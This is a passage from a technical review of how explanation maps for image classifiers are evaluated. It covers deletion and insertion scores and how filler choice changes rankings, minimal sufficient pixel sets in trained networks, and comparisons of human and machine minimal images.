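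Other scores combine size and importance in one number. Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, explain misclassified photographs by swapping in internal features from correctly classified ones until the label is right. They then map the features that became stronger for the correct class. Their Compact Activation Score for such a map is

$$\xi = C \times \frac{P_T}{P_A}$$

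where $C$ is the activation in the map as a share of the total, $P_T$ is the number of cells in the network's feature map and $P_A$ is the number of cells the explanation marks. A map that holds 30% of the activation in 5% of the cells scores 6.

If both sums use the same activations, $\xi$ is the average activation of a marked cell divided by the average over all cells. Marking only the strongest cell would then give the highest possible score, even if deleting that cell hardly affected the label. The formula includes no deletion test, so a high $\xi$ doesn't show that the marked cells are necessary or sufficient for the label.

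Zhang and colleagues report $\xi$ alongside insertion and deletion scores, and the three scores sometimes rank methods differently. On photographs of dogs with a ResNet-50, their method had the highest $\xi$, at 10.45, but the older method SCOUT had a better deletion score (11.2% against 12.1%) with a $\xi$ of only 6.19. Their deletion test uses blur, while Petsiuk and colleagues use a flat colour, so deletion scores from the two papers are not comparable.

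### Different fillers, different winners

The choice of filler can change which method scores best, even when nothing else changes. Picard and colleagues computed deletion scores for more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using the same ResNet-50 throughout. The ranking changed so much between fillers that someone could choose a filler to make a favoured method look good. Deletion rankings were just as unreliable for a vision transformer.

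They show that the problem exists even for a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. Setting a pixel to zero lowers the score by $w_i x_i$, so the best map under this test ranks pixels by that product. Adding random noise to a pixel instead changes the score by an amount that depends on the weight and the noise, not on the pixel's original value. For example, blacking out a bright pixel with value 0.9 and weight 1 lowers the score by 0.9, while blacking out a dark pixel with value 0.1 and weight 3 lowers it by only 0.3, so the bright pixel ranks higher. Adding noise that averages 0.5 changes the score by an average of 0.5 for the bright pixel and 1.5 for the dark one, which reverses the ranking.

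Picard and colleagues conclude that methods based on the product are optimal for zeros and methods based on the weights are optimal for noise. The claim about noise needs correcting. Their noise is always positive, so it raises the score wherever the weight is positive, and the lowest deletion score comes from starting with the lowest weights. The main point, that the two fillers favour different orders, still holds.

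Neither filler is wrong, since a pixel's importance depends on what replaces it. Samek and colleagues give the example of a handwritten "3", where the missing stroke on the left is strong evidence that the digit is not an 8. On a black background, black filler leaves that gap unchanged, so a map that marks the gap gains nothing in a deletion test. White filler would close the gap and might well change the label.

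In tests with 11 fillers and 14,000 explanations, insertion rankings changed much less. This is only partly reassuring, because insertion starts from very unusual images, and Picard and colleagues think it mainly rewards maps that make the image look normal again in a few steps. Blücher and colleagues had tested six methods and found that the insertion score minus the deletion score was fairly stable, but Picard and colleagues tested 12 methods with a wider choice of fillers and found it as unstable as the other scores.

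Deletion scores can still be informative if a method outperforms others with several very different fillers. A small lead with one filler is weak evidence that a method is more faithful.

### Scoring by repainting

Generative filling can also distort scores, because the generator may restore the cue that a map marked. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them (an example from Picard and colleagues) and the generator restores the snow, a map that correctly marks the snow gets a bad deletion score.

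Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, avoid this by specifying what the generator paints. They take the classifier's second choice of label and have the image generator Stable Diffusion repaint the 10 to 50% of patches that a map ranks highest to match it. The map scores only if the classifier's label changes to that class. An ordinary deletion test that counts label changes would also count one that happened because the picture became a "jigsaw puzzle".

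The points depend on a second check, in which the same explanation method produces a new map for the new label. The score is the share of that map's top pixels that either lie in the repainted area or already supported the new label in the original photograph.

Cohen and colleagues compare this repainting score with scores based on deletion, blurring and filling with the average colour by measuring how far each separates real explanation methods from random maps. They rescale every score from 0 to 1. On VGG, a convolutional network, the average distance from random was 0.55 for repainting, 0.42 for blurring, 0.18 for deletion and 0.10 for the average colour. On a vision transformer, blurring did about as well as repainting.

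On convolutional networks, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored best on all three older tests, while GradCAM or FullGrad scored best on repainting. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad does well on the older tests because its scattered pixels confuse the classifier. That is plausible, given how much damage scattered patches do. But their own test penalizes scattered maps, because the generator works poorly with isolated pixels and needs whole patches.

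The repainting score measures whether a region has room for convincing evidence of another class, not whether the region was necessary for the original label. Even a region that the classifier ignored may have that room. A method that always marked the centre of the image could score well. The main object is often there, so repainting the centre would often change the label. The method would then mark the centre again, entirely inside the repainted area, and earn full points. The smallest region tested is also 10% of the image, so the test cannot assess a mask that covers only 2%.

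In a study with 22 participants, people strongly preferred the maps that the repainting score ranked highest. Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign of both faithfulness and plausibility. But the participants chose the map that best fitted the picture and the predicted label, so they could judge only plausibility.

### When two scores test different claims

Some disagreements would remain even with a perfect filler. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare eight criteria and sort them into three groups:

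- **Dependence:** changing the marked features should change the output. AOPC belongs here, and so does comprehensiveness, $s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$, the drop after removing region $R$.
- **Retained support:** the marked features should be enough, or changing the others should make no difference. Insertion belongs here, and so does sufficiency, $s(x)-s(x^{R})$, the drop when only $R$ remains, which should be small.
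- **Correspondence:** the numbers in the map should predict the size of each change. If a map gives a patch a value of 0.3, removing the patch should lower the score by 0.3. An on-off mask has no such numbers to test.

They prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a correspondence score called infidelity can disagree about which of two explanations of the same output is better. A variation on the waterbird rules shows how the first two can disagree. Suppose a classifier labels an image "waterbird" if it contains both the beak and the eye, or two patches of water. Keeping only the mask {beak, eye} preserves the label, but removing it changes nothing, because the water remains. Removing the mask {beak, water 1} changes the label, because it breaks both pairs, but keeping only that mask doesn't preserve the label.

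Both masks cover two patches, so size does not decide between them. Comprehensiveness prefers {beak, water 1}, and sufficiency prefers {beak, eye}.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither criterion is the true measure of faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if its claim about the model is correct, but a marked region could mean either that the prediction depends on those pixels or that those pixels are enough to produce it. The choice between these claims has to depend on the explanation's intended use. Their case study is US credit law, which requires lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing a loan, and even there the law determines only some of the choices.

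People compute deletion masks to find what a prediction depends on, so dependence criteria are the right test for them. A poor insertion score doesn't count against a deletion mask unless someone claims that the mask contains all the evidence the classifier needs.

### Comparing drops at equal area

Larger masks usually cause larger drops in the class score, which can make a bad mask look better than a good one. Dadras and colleagues show this with a ResNet-50 trained to recognise types of photographic composition. They hid different regions of the image, either by blurring them or by filling them with the image's average colour, and measured the fall in the class score before softmax.

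| Region hidden | Drop with blur | Drop with average colour | Labels lost with average colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| marked by experts | 1.02 | 2.03 | 21% |
| random, same area as the experts' | 0.16 | 0.38 | 3% |
| drawn by a trained network | 1.16 | 2.80 | 28% |
| whole image | 2.31 | 4.08 | 76% |

Hiding the whole image causes the largest drop with either filler, so it would score higher than the experts' regions if the drop were the only score, even though a mask of the whole image explains nothing. Comparing the experts' regions with random regions of the same size is more useful. With the average colour as filler, hiding the experts' regions causes a drop more than five times as large as hiding random ones. The classifier therefore depends on the regions that experts mark, or on things close to them.

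The trained network's masks also caused larger drops than the experts' regions, but 39% of the masks' area lay outside those regions. It is unclear whether the masks contain evidence that the experts missed or just cover more of the picture. Masks that matched the experts' regions poorly (Dice score 0.41) caused a drop of 1.75, while better-matching masks (0.67) caused a drop of 1.31. Dadras and colleagues take results like these as evidence that what people mark and what affects a classifier are related but not interchangeable. They may well be right, but about half the area of the poorly matching masks lay outside the experts' regions, compared with 7% for the others, so the extra area could explain some of the difference.

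Dividing each drop by the mask's area does not solve the problem. In the worked example, masking the first quarter of map A lowers confidence by 0.60, or 2.4 per unit of area, while masking the first half lowers it by 0.80, or 1.6 per unit. The smaller mask scores better only because the curve flattens as the mask grows. Comparing drops at the same mask area, or comparing whole curves, is safer.

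### Methods that optimise their own score

A search for the mask that leaves the classifier least confident will do well on a deletion score that uses the same classifier and filler, because the search has already minimised nearly the same quantity. Adversarial artefacts may also explain part of its success.

Cai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wang and Wang that makes this point about deletion-style scores in general. Wang and Wang optimised the score directly and obtained orders of deletion that maximised the change in the prediction without reflecting how the model worked. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* instead trains classifiers so that their explanations get better insertion and deletion scores. This may make the classifiers easier to explain, but a good score afterwards mainly confirms that the training worked.

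Even without artefacts, searching for the mask that lowers confidence most inflates the measured drop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that masks over irrelevant parts of an image lower confidence by 5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the drops follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 such masks will lower confidence by about 21 points by chance. Comparing it with a single random mask would wrongly suggest that it covers something relevant.

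A method that optimises deletion needs to be tested on something it did not optimise. Fong and Vedaldi, for example, tested simplified masks and different ways of filling the deleted region. Random masks of the same area are a fair control only if the comparison uses the best of as many random masks as the method tried.

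## Minimal pixel sets measured in trained networks

When researchers measure minimal regions in ordinary trained classifiers, they nearly always measure sufficient regions, meaning pixels that preserve the network's classification on their own. They have repeatedly found that a few percent of an image is enough. There is much less evidence on whether deleting those pixels from the full image would change the classification.

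### Confident answers from about 24 pixels

The best-known measurements come from Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. Their sufficient input subsets are minimal sets of pixels $S$ that satisfy

$$f_c(x_S) \ge \tau$$

Here $f_c$ is the confidence in the original label, and $x_S$ is the image with every pixel outside $S$ replaced by the dataset's average colour. The threshold $\tau$ is 0.99 for CIFAR-10 and 0.9 for ImageNet.

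Backward selection finds the minimal pixel sets. The program tries masking each pixel, masks the one that lowers confidence least, and repeats this until the whole image is blank. It then restores pixels in reverse order until confidence reaches the threshold. This takes about half a million runs of the network for a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 1,024 pixels, but would take about 4 billion for an ImageNet photograph. The faster version used for ImageNet estimates the effect of masking each pixel from the gradient and masks 100 pixels at a time.

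For three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the minimal pixel sets covered an average of 2.2 to 2.5% of the image, or about 24 pixels. For Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the average was 9.1%, and class averages ranged from 1.1% for "bearskin" to 40% for "English foxhound". These averages include only images that the network classified with at least the threshold confidence. Fewer than half of the ImageNet validation photographs met that threshold.

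A ResNet20 given only the top-ranked 5% of pixels in each CIFAR-10 test picture classified 92.5% of the pictures correctly, the same as with whole pictures, and was slightly more confident on average. With a random 5% of pixels, its accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Four people who looked at selected 5% subsets named the right class only 19% of the time.

Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that contain nothing meaningful to a person. On ImageNet, the minimal pixel set for a pizza lay mostly on the outline of the plate and the table, and the sets for a traffic light and a street sign were in the sky. The set for a giant panda contained bamboo, which is closer to an ordinary contextual shortcut.

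Carter and colleagues tested whether overconfidence could explain the small sets by recalibrating the networks so that confidence matched accuracy more closely. The ResNet18 sets grew only from 2.5% to 3.5% of the picture. The VGG16 sets grew to 8.3%, but only 23 of the 10,000 test pictures still reached 99% confidence.

### What retraining on the selected pixels shows

To test whether the selected pixels contain real statistical signals, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on those pixels alone. A ResNet20 trained on the selected 5% of pixels in each training image correctly classified 92.5% of test images from their selected 5%, compared with 50% for one trained and tested on random 5% subsets.

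The original network helped choose the pixels in the test pictures too, because backward selection keeps the pixels that best support whatever label that network gave. There are more than $10^{86}$ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, so the choice could easily reveal which of the ten labels the network gave, and a new network could learn to infer the label from it. The same kind of leak affects ROAR.

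The accuracies of networks trained on each other's pixels fit this suspicion.

| Pixels chosen by | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| nobody (whole pictures) | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |

A network's accuracy on a small set of pixels depends almost entirely on which network chose them. A ResNet20 does better with 5% of the pixels than with whole images when the stronger ResNet18 chose them, while a ResNet18 does worse than usual on pixels chosen by ResNet20. Much of the signal in these pixels seems to be the prediction of the network that chose them, although Carter and colleagues may be right to conclude that the pixels contain signals any architecture can use.

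The ImageNet results are less clear. An Inception v3 trained on selected 10% subsets got 71.4% right, compared with 64.5% for random subsets and 77.2% for whole photographs. But random subsets did slightly better on top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the true label is among the network's top five guesses, at 85.4% against 83.7%. One would expect this if the selection mainly revealed the first network's top answer. For a ResNet50, the selected subsets led on both measures, but by 10 points on top-one accuracy and only about 1 on top-five.

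Leakage cannot explain the original finding, because the first ResNet20 had never trained on masked pictures and so could not have learned a code in the masks. It was confident when it saw only 24 pixels. Still, finding those pixels by querying the network half a million times resembles an adversarial attack. Carter and colleagues point out that every visible pixel is unmodified, unlike in an adversarial example. But flat colour replaces all the others, and the choice of which pixels to keep can create a pattern that the photograph never contained, like the artificial barn that Kolek and colleagues found.

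### Where the pixels lie depends on the search

The pixels selected for ResNet20 clustered along the bottom border of the image because of how the program handled ties, which occurred when masking any of several pixels had the same effect. When Carter and colleagues broke ties at random on 1,000 test images, the selected pixels were mostly near the centre.

Carter and colleagues also ran the faster, gradient-based search on CIFAR-10, and this time the pixels lay mostly near the edges. The location of the pixels can therefore depend on the search method, even with the same classifier and images. This matters for ImageNet, where only the faster search was practical. There, Inception v3's pixel sets were concentrated along the borders of photographs, and the researchers inferred that the network relies heavily on backgrounds.

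Every set passed the confidence test, so both searches correctly show which pixels are sufficient, but this does not show that the network needed the border. The faster search often masked the most salient pixels first without lowering the network's confidence, which suggests that the network could do without them while the rest of the photograph was visible.

These results also do not establish that the pixels are shortcuts, which would have to fail when conditions change. On CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test pictures with added noise, blur and other damage, ResNet18 classified 75.2% correctly from selected 5% subsets and 75.1% from whole pictures. On CIFAR-10.1, a set of newly collected pictures, it classified 89.4% and 88.9% correctly. The selected pixels did not fail sooner than the whole pictures, but this result was almost guaranteed because the program again chose pixels that supported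 the network's own answer.

### Smaller sets in larger models

Kelly and colleagues compared 15 classifiers using ReX, which hides blocks of an image and then restores pixels in order of importance. A set of pixels counts as sufficient if the classifier gives it the original top label, however low the confidence. The table gives the range across the three models in each family for 500 ImageNet photographs with known labels.

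| Family | Average sufficient set, share of image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.0–8.1% | 88.0–89.4% |
| EVA | 5.4–7.0% | 89.0–89.4% |
| ViT | 9.9–15.6% | 87.2–90.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 13.4–14.4% | 82.8–84.2% |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0% | 80.0–84.0% |

EVA and ViT are transformers, and the other three families are convolutional. Kelly and colleagues suggest that the very small sets of the largest models may indicate overfitting. Overfitting usually means that a model does well on its training images and badly on new ones, but the families with the smallest sets were more accurate on these held-out photographs than the Inception and ResNet models. Any problem would have to appear on photographs from a different source, and the study doesn't compare the models on such photographs.

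An alternative explanation is that some models cope better with mostly blank images. Kelly and colleagues also mention this, and say that set size seems to be a good indicator of how robust a model is to ReX's masking. The pretraining of two model families fits this explanation. EVA's developers pretrained it to predict the missing content of partly hidden images, and ConvNeXt V2's developers did something similar, so both families learned from incomplete images before they learned ImageNet's labels.

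Training on images with missing pixels can also enlarge the sufficient sets. This happened when Carter and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with a random 20% of pixels blanked, and accuracy on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C rose by 5 to 6 points. Perhaps this training removed some of the brittle patterns that backward selection exploits, whereas masked pretraining teaches a network to handle large missing areas.

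I think the tolerance explanation is more likely than overfitting for EVA and ConvNeXt, but we cannot tell from this comparison because the model families also differ in size, training data and input resolution. A better test would be to train one architecture with and without masked pretraining, then compare set sizes and accuracy under distribution shift.

The sets also lie in different places. On a photograph of a seashell, the other models' sets clustered near the top of the shell, and ResNet-152's set shared no pixels with one of them. The average Dice overlap between the sets of the best models from each family ranged from 0.14 (EVA and Inception) to 0.30 (ConvNeXt and ViT). Part of the low overlap is due to differences in set size, since a set covering 5.4% of an image can have a Dice score of at most 0.38 with one covering 23%, even if the larger set contains all of the smaller one.

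### Whether mistakes have smaller sets

The two studies disagree about how the size of a sufficient set relates to misclassification. Carter and colleagues found that misclassified images had smaller sets than correctly classified ones in all three networks and at every confidence threshold. They take this as a sign that small sets go with poor generalisation.

Kelly and colleagues found that misclassified images had larger minimal pixel sets, by 2.6% after allowing for differences between models. This must mean percentage points of image area, because the gaps for the 15 models average about 2.5 points. They call the effect small, but EVA Giant's sets were a quarter larger for misclassified images, averaging 6.5% of the image compared with 5.2% for correctly classified ones.

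The studies define "sufficient" differently, which probably explains part of their disagreement. Suppose a network gives "television" 35% confidence and "home theater" 33%. Masking can easily reverse the order, so the search may have to restore a lot of the photograph before "television" leads again. Many mistakes have similarly narrow margins. The ReX study includes them, but Carter and colleagues exclude them because they only examine pictures that start above the confidence threshold.

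That explains why mistakes might have larger sets in one study, but not why they have smaller sets in the other. Even among the pictures that Carter and colleagues kept, the network was less confident about its mistakes, which should have made their sets larger. Perhaps a network is rarely 99% sure of a wrong answer unless some small pattern is very misleading, and then a few pixels are enough to reproduce the mistake. The evidence for a confident correct answer may be spread more widely.

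Applying both rules to the same network and pictures would test this. Kelly and colleagues propose using set size as an extra check on whether a decision is likely to be correct. The check would first need calibrating for the particular network and search method, since the relationship between set size and correctness can go in either direction.

### Whether one network's pixels work for another

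Carter and colleagues found that pixel subsets transferred very poorly between networks. One ResNet18 classified 94.8% of its own 5% subsets correctly, but another ResNet18, trained in the same way from different starting weights, classified 25.8% of them correctly. ResNet20 got 29.2% right and VGG16 got 27.5%. They conclude that many different patterns in CIFAR-10 would let a network reach high accuracy.

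Smoother masks seem to transfer much better. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, present SEAMS, a gradient search for sufficient regions that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}\big[\lVert g(\mathcal{A}(\tilde{x})) - g(x) \rVert^2\big] + \lambda\alpha$$

Here $g$ is the output to preserve, such as the probability of a label, and $\tilde{x}$ is the masked version of photograph $x$. The budget $\alpha$ limits how much of the photograph stays visible, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty on it. The hidden areas contain a mix of a blurred and a heavily distorted copy of the photograph. At each step, $\mathcal{A}$ randomly crops, rotates and recolours the masked photograph, so a mask that works only for an exact arrangement of pixels does badly.

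The masks for ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny shared only about 13% of their combined area, compared with about 60% for two runs on the same network. Even so, each network's mask worked fairly well on the other network. The table shows the average probability of the original label when 10% of the pixels are visible and ROAD's method of averaging neighbours fills in the rest.

| Visible pixels | ViT-S/16 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
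|---|---|---|
| SEAMS mask for ViT-S/16 | 58.8% | 53.6% |
| SEAMS mask for ConvNeXt-Tiny | 60.3% | 67.7% |
| random scattered pixels | 51.6% | 43.9% |
| box in the centre | 13.5% | 17.4% |

The ConvNeXt mask even did slightly better on ViT-S/16 than the mask computed for ViT-S/16 itself. But random pixels also did well, because ROAD can reconstruct much of a photograph from evenly scattered pixels. The transferred masks beat random pixels by only 9 to 10 points.

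Comparing with random pixels makes the two studies look less contradictory. Carter and colleagues' transferred subsets scored 26 to 29%, while random subsets scored 10%, so they too contained something that other networks could use. The difference is that their subsets had an enormous advantage on the network that chose them, about 85 points over random pixels, and only about a fifth of it survived the transfer. ConvNeXt's SEAMS mask had an advantage of 24 points on its own network and kept more than a third of it, while ViT's mask lost none. (The first study measured accuracy and the second probability, so these fractions are only a rough guide.)

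The likely reason is that picking single pixels against a flat colour lets the search exploit one network's peculiarities. Jiang and colleagues provide some support for this with cross-testing, in which they computed importance maps for one network on a coarse 28 by 28 grid and measured insertion scores on another. With blur as the filler, VGG19 scored 0.94 using its own maps and 0.65 using ConvNeXt-T's. With a flat filler, the scores were 0.62 and 0.32, a proportionally larger drop.

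Maps also transferred unevenly between networks. With blur, VGG19's maps scored 0.82 on ConvNeXt-T, much better than ConvNeXt-T's maps did on VGG19. Jiang and colleagues think the older networks use fewer features and that newer networks also use most of them.

They also report deletion scores, which are more relevant to necessary regions. With a flat filler, VGG19's deletion score was 0.08 with its own maps and 0.10 to 0.13 with those of five other networks. Lower scores are better, so the other networks' maps were nearly as good at finding pixels whose removal disrupts VGG19's classification. However, they report no comparison with random maps, and flat patches can disrupt classification a lot wherever they are.

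The blur in SEAMS has its own drawback, because the network can still use information in the blurred area. On ten photographs, masks for ViT-S/16 with an average budget of 1.7% preserved a 93% probability for the label when the rest of the image was blurred, but 68% when it was grey. For a photograph of a coucal, a bird, the probability fell from 100% to 26%. It would therefore be misleading to say that 1.7% of the pixels were sufficient by themselves.

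### Several sufficient sets in one image

Low overlap between networks is less surprising if each image contains several sufficient sets. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) introduced structured attention graphs to display these sets. The method searches for different combinations of image patches that each sustain the prediction, and the graph shows how confidence changes as patches are removed from each combination.

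Jiang and colleagues ran this search on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 49 patches. With blur as the filler, 13 networks averaged 7 to 13 minimal sets per photograph, each set keeping at least 90% of the original confidence. The average set contained 5.5 to 8.8 patches, or 11 to 18% of the image.

Kelly and colleagues object that a pixel set that keeps at least 90% of the network's original confidence may not keep the original top label. If the network gave that label 30% confidence on the whole photograph, the set needs to reach only 27%, and another label could score higher. This cannot happen when the original confidence is above about 56%, because 90% of that is more than half.

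Jiang and colleagues test whether a network needs all the patches in a set jointly by removing them one at a time and counting the smaller combinations, called sub-explanations, that keep at least half the original confidence. There should be few sub-explanations if the patches work like a strict AND, and many if each patch just adds some confidence.

| Network | Sets per image (blur) | Patches per set (blur) | Patches per set (grey) | Sub-explanations (blur) | Sub-explanations (grey) |
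|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 297 | 234 |
| LeViT-256 | 12.6 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 254 | 235 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 5,360 | 769 |
| Swin-T | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 7,268 | 1,374 |

Swin-T, a transformer, has many more sub-explanations than ResNet50, so it seems to build confidence from many parts. LeViT-256 is also a transformer, but it was trained partly to imitate a convolutional network and behaves more like one. It has many small sets of patches that can replace each other, and its confidence drops quickly when patches are removed from a set.

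Normalization explained more of the difference than the choice between transformers and convolution did. Jiang and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T with batch normalization, which rescales each of a network's internal channels separately, in place of layer normalization, which rescales them together. The number of sub-explanations fell by about 78% in both models, from 3,090 to 673 in ConvNeXt-T and from 4,276 to 943 in Swin-T, while accuracy fell by half a point. They suggest that batch normalization lets a few strong channels dominate the prediction. This is better evidence than a comparison of finished models because little else changed.

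Sub-explanation counts need to be compared with caution because larger sets tend to produce higher counts. A set of eight patches has 254 smaller non-empty combinations, while a set of six has only 62. The filler also has a large effect. Swin-T had more sub-explanations than ResNet50 with both fillers, but the ratio was about 24 with blur and only about 6 with grey. Swin-T needed more patches per set than ResNet50 with blur but fewer with grey, so the claim that it needs larger sets depends on the filler.

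Knowing about several sets helps people predict what a network will do. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes a study in which people predicted a network's behaviour on partly covered images that had multiple explanations. Their accuracy was 57% without an explanation and 86% with structured attention graphs. With ordinary heat maps, it was slightly lower than with no explanation, perhaps because people concentrated on the one region that the map showed.

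Kelly and colleagues report no multiple sets in their medical image datasets, although ReX can look for them. This is plausible for a scan with a single tumour, where perhaps no other part of the image is enough to sustain the label.

A deletion mask for a monotonic classifier must damage every sufficient set. The number of sets a network has is still a poor guide to the size of the mask, because the sets can share patches. If all ten sets in a photograph of a bird include the patch with the beak, deleting that patch damages them all.

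### Measured sizes of necessary and complete regions

Kelly and Chockler come closest to measuring necessary regions directly. They rank the pixels with ReX, then copy them one at a time from the photograph onto a blank image, blanking each one in the photograph as they go. They stop when the classifier gives the new image the original label with enough confidence and no longer gives the photograph that label. As a set, the copied pixels are then sufficient and necessary for the label, although the set may include pixels it does not need.

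In tests of a ResNet50, a MobileNet and a Swin-T on three collections of photographs, sufficient pixel sets averaged about 4% of the image. Complete sets that matched the original confidence exactly averaged about 53%.

The 53% includes many pixels that only adjust the confidence, sometimes downwards, as in the photograph of the washbasin, so it doesn't measure the size of a typical deletion mask. A region that only has to change the label when deleted could be much smaller. Kelly and Chockler give no average for necessary regions alone, so their results don't show whether the networks' deletion masks are usually closer to 4% of the image or to half of it.

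The sizes also depend on how the program ranks pixels. Sufficient sets averaged 14% of the image with rankings from LIME. With Grad-CAM, which ranks pixels using the network's internal layers, the sets averaged about 5% for ResNet50 but 61% for Swin-T. The complete sets that matched the original confidence varied much less, from 53 to 59% across the three methods.

The new label after deletion was usually fairly close to the original in ImageNet's hierarchy of classes. When Kelly and Chockler removed the complete region from a photograph of a colobus monkey, for example, ResNet50's label changed to "guenon", another kind of monkey. They conclude that the network uses the muzzle to distinguish between kinds of monkey. The muzzle would be a genuine cue if it remains reliable in other settings, and the new label makes it unlikely that the blank patch simply disrupted the classification.

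## Minimal images in human and machine recognition

People's recognition can fail as abruptly as a classifier's when a small part of a picture disappears, so such a failure doesn't show that the classifier relied on poor evidence. Experiments on this effect nearly always use crops, which test whether a region is sufficient for recognition, not whether it is necessary.

### How people lose an object

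Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, looked for the smallest crops that people could still recognise. They started with a picture of a whole object. Whenever at least half of the participants named an image correctly, the researchers tested slightly reduced versions of it, either a 20% smaller crop or the same crop at 20% lower resolution. The search stopped when most people recognised a crop but most failed on each of its reduced versions. Such a crop is called a minimal recognisable configuration, or minimal image, and a typical picture contained about 15 of them.

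The recognition gap is the share of people who recognise the minimal image minus the share who recognise a reduced version. If 90% recognise the minimal image and 20% recognise the reduced version, the gap is 0.7. The average gap for people was 0.71. The search guarantees some gap, but a fall from 55% to 45% would have been enough to qualify, so people's recognition dropped much more than the search required.

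The size of the gap depends partly on which reduced version is compared with the original crop. According to *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020), Ullman and colleagues used the version that people recognised least. If 80% of people recognise a crop, and 45%, 30% and 10% recognise its reduced versions, the gap is 0.70 with the least recognised version and 0.35 with the most recognised.

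On the same crops, the computer models of the time had an average gap of only 0.14. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that are "critical for recognition" and that the models lacked. However, the models mostly failed to recognise the minimal images, so their recognition rate could not fall much when those images were reduced further.

People also find minimal images hard to recognise. *What takes the brain so long* (2020) reports that recognising them takes hundreds to thousands of milliseconds, much longer than recognising a full object. The steep drop therefore occurs where people are already near the limit of what they can recognise.

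### Networks have sharp drops on their own crops

Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, searched for crops on which networks, not people, are fragile. They ran VGG-16, Inception and ResNet on every possible square crop of several sizes from 500 ImageNet photographs. A crop counts as a fragile recognition image if shifting it by one pixel or shrinking its side length by two pixels changes the network's answer from correct to wrong or the reverse.

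Nearly 8% of crops with sides 20% as long as the photograph's shorter side were fragile for ResNet under at least one way of shrinking them. For crops with sides 80% as long, the rate was almost 2%. A crop most closely matches a human minimal image when every possible shrink changes the result, and about 0.4% of the smaller crops met that condition. Shrinking a crop turned wrong answers into correct ones about as often as the reverse, which is another sign that these networks are not monotonic.

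Srivastava and colleagues showed 40 fragile crops and their slightly shrunken versions to separate groups of 20 people. Recognition rates differed by 14.5 percentage points on average, much less than the 56-point difference in the networks' confidence. If the human figure is an average of absolute differences, chance alone would account for most of it, because groups of 20 easily differ by around 10 points.

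Funke and colleagues reran the original search, replacing the participants with BagNet-33, a network that uses only local features up to 33 by 33 pixels. Starting from a whole picture, the program cropped it or lowered its resolution, kept the version with the highest probability for the correct class, and repeated this until every reduced version fell below 0.5. They measured the gap in probability between each minimal crop and its best reduced version, which made a large gap harder to get than a comparison with the worst version would have. On the pictures from the 2016 study, the average gap was 0.99. For a pair of glasses, the probability fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in one step.

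This result reflects a change of both crops and network, since BagNet-33 was not among the models tested in 2016. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, come closer to separating the two effects. They trained networks to classify tiny greyscale pictures in ten classes from the single most informative square patch. They then looked for patches where the network had more than 50% confidence in the correct class, but did not for any of the nine patches inside them that were two pixels smaller. Confidence dropped by an average of 0.64 from such a patch to its best smaller patch. When they tested the same kind of network on human minimal images of an aeroplane and a bird, the average drop was only 0.11, which is close to the 2016 figure but comes from just two pictures.

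| Recogniser | Crops selected using | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| people, Ullman and colleagues | people | 0.71 |
| models of 2016, Ullman and colleagues | people | 0.14 |
| BagNet-33, Funke and colleagues | the same network | 0.99 |
| patch networks, Fonaryov and Lindenbaum | the same networks | 0.64 |
| patch networks, Fonaryov and Lindenbaum | people | 0.11 |
| ImageNet networks, Srivastava and colleagues | the same networks | 0.56 |
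| people, Srivastava and colleagues | networks | 0.15 |

The sizes of the drops cannot be compared exactly, because the studies remove different amounts of the image and measure either the share of people who recognise it or a network's confidence. But the drops are consistently large when the crops were selected using the recogniser under test and small when they were selected using another. Funke and colleagues point out that, by the reasoning of the 2016 study, people's small drop on crops chosen for networks would prove that people lack features critical for recognition, which is absurd.

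This problem can still arise in recent work. *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations* (Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky et al., 2026) repeated the human search on 36 first-person kitchen videos with thousands of participants. People's recognition fell by 31 to 43 percentage points, depending on the action, while the change in confidence of Side4Video, a video model, ranged from a 2-point rise to a 19-point fall. The crops were again selected using people. A different model had also got half of the videos badly wrong, so some of the near-zero gaps may have occurred because Side4Video's confidence was already low.

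### Sharp drops in single pictures, smooth curves on average

Fonaryov and Lindenbaum plotted confidence in the correct class against patch size for each of 5,000 test pictures. In 3,492 of them, confidence fell by more than 0.5 between two neighbouring sizes. Average accuracy still declined smoothly as patches shrank, because the drops came at different sizes in different pictures.

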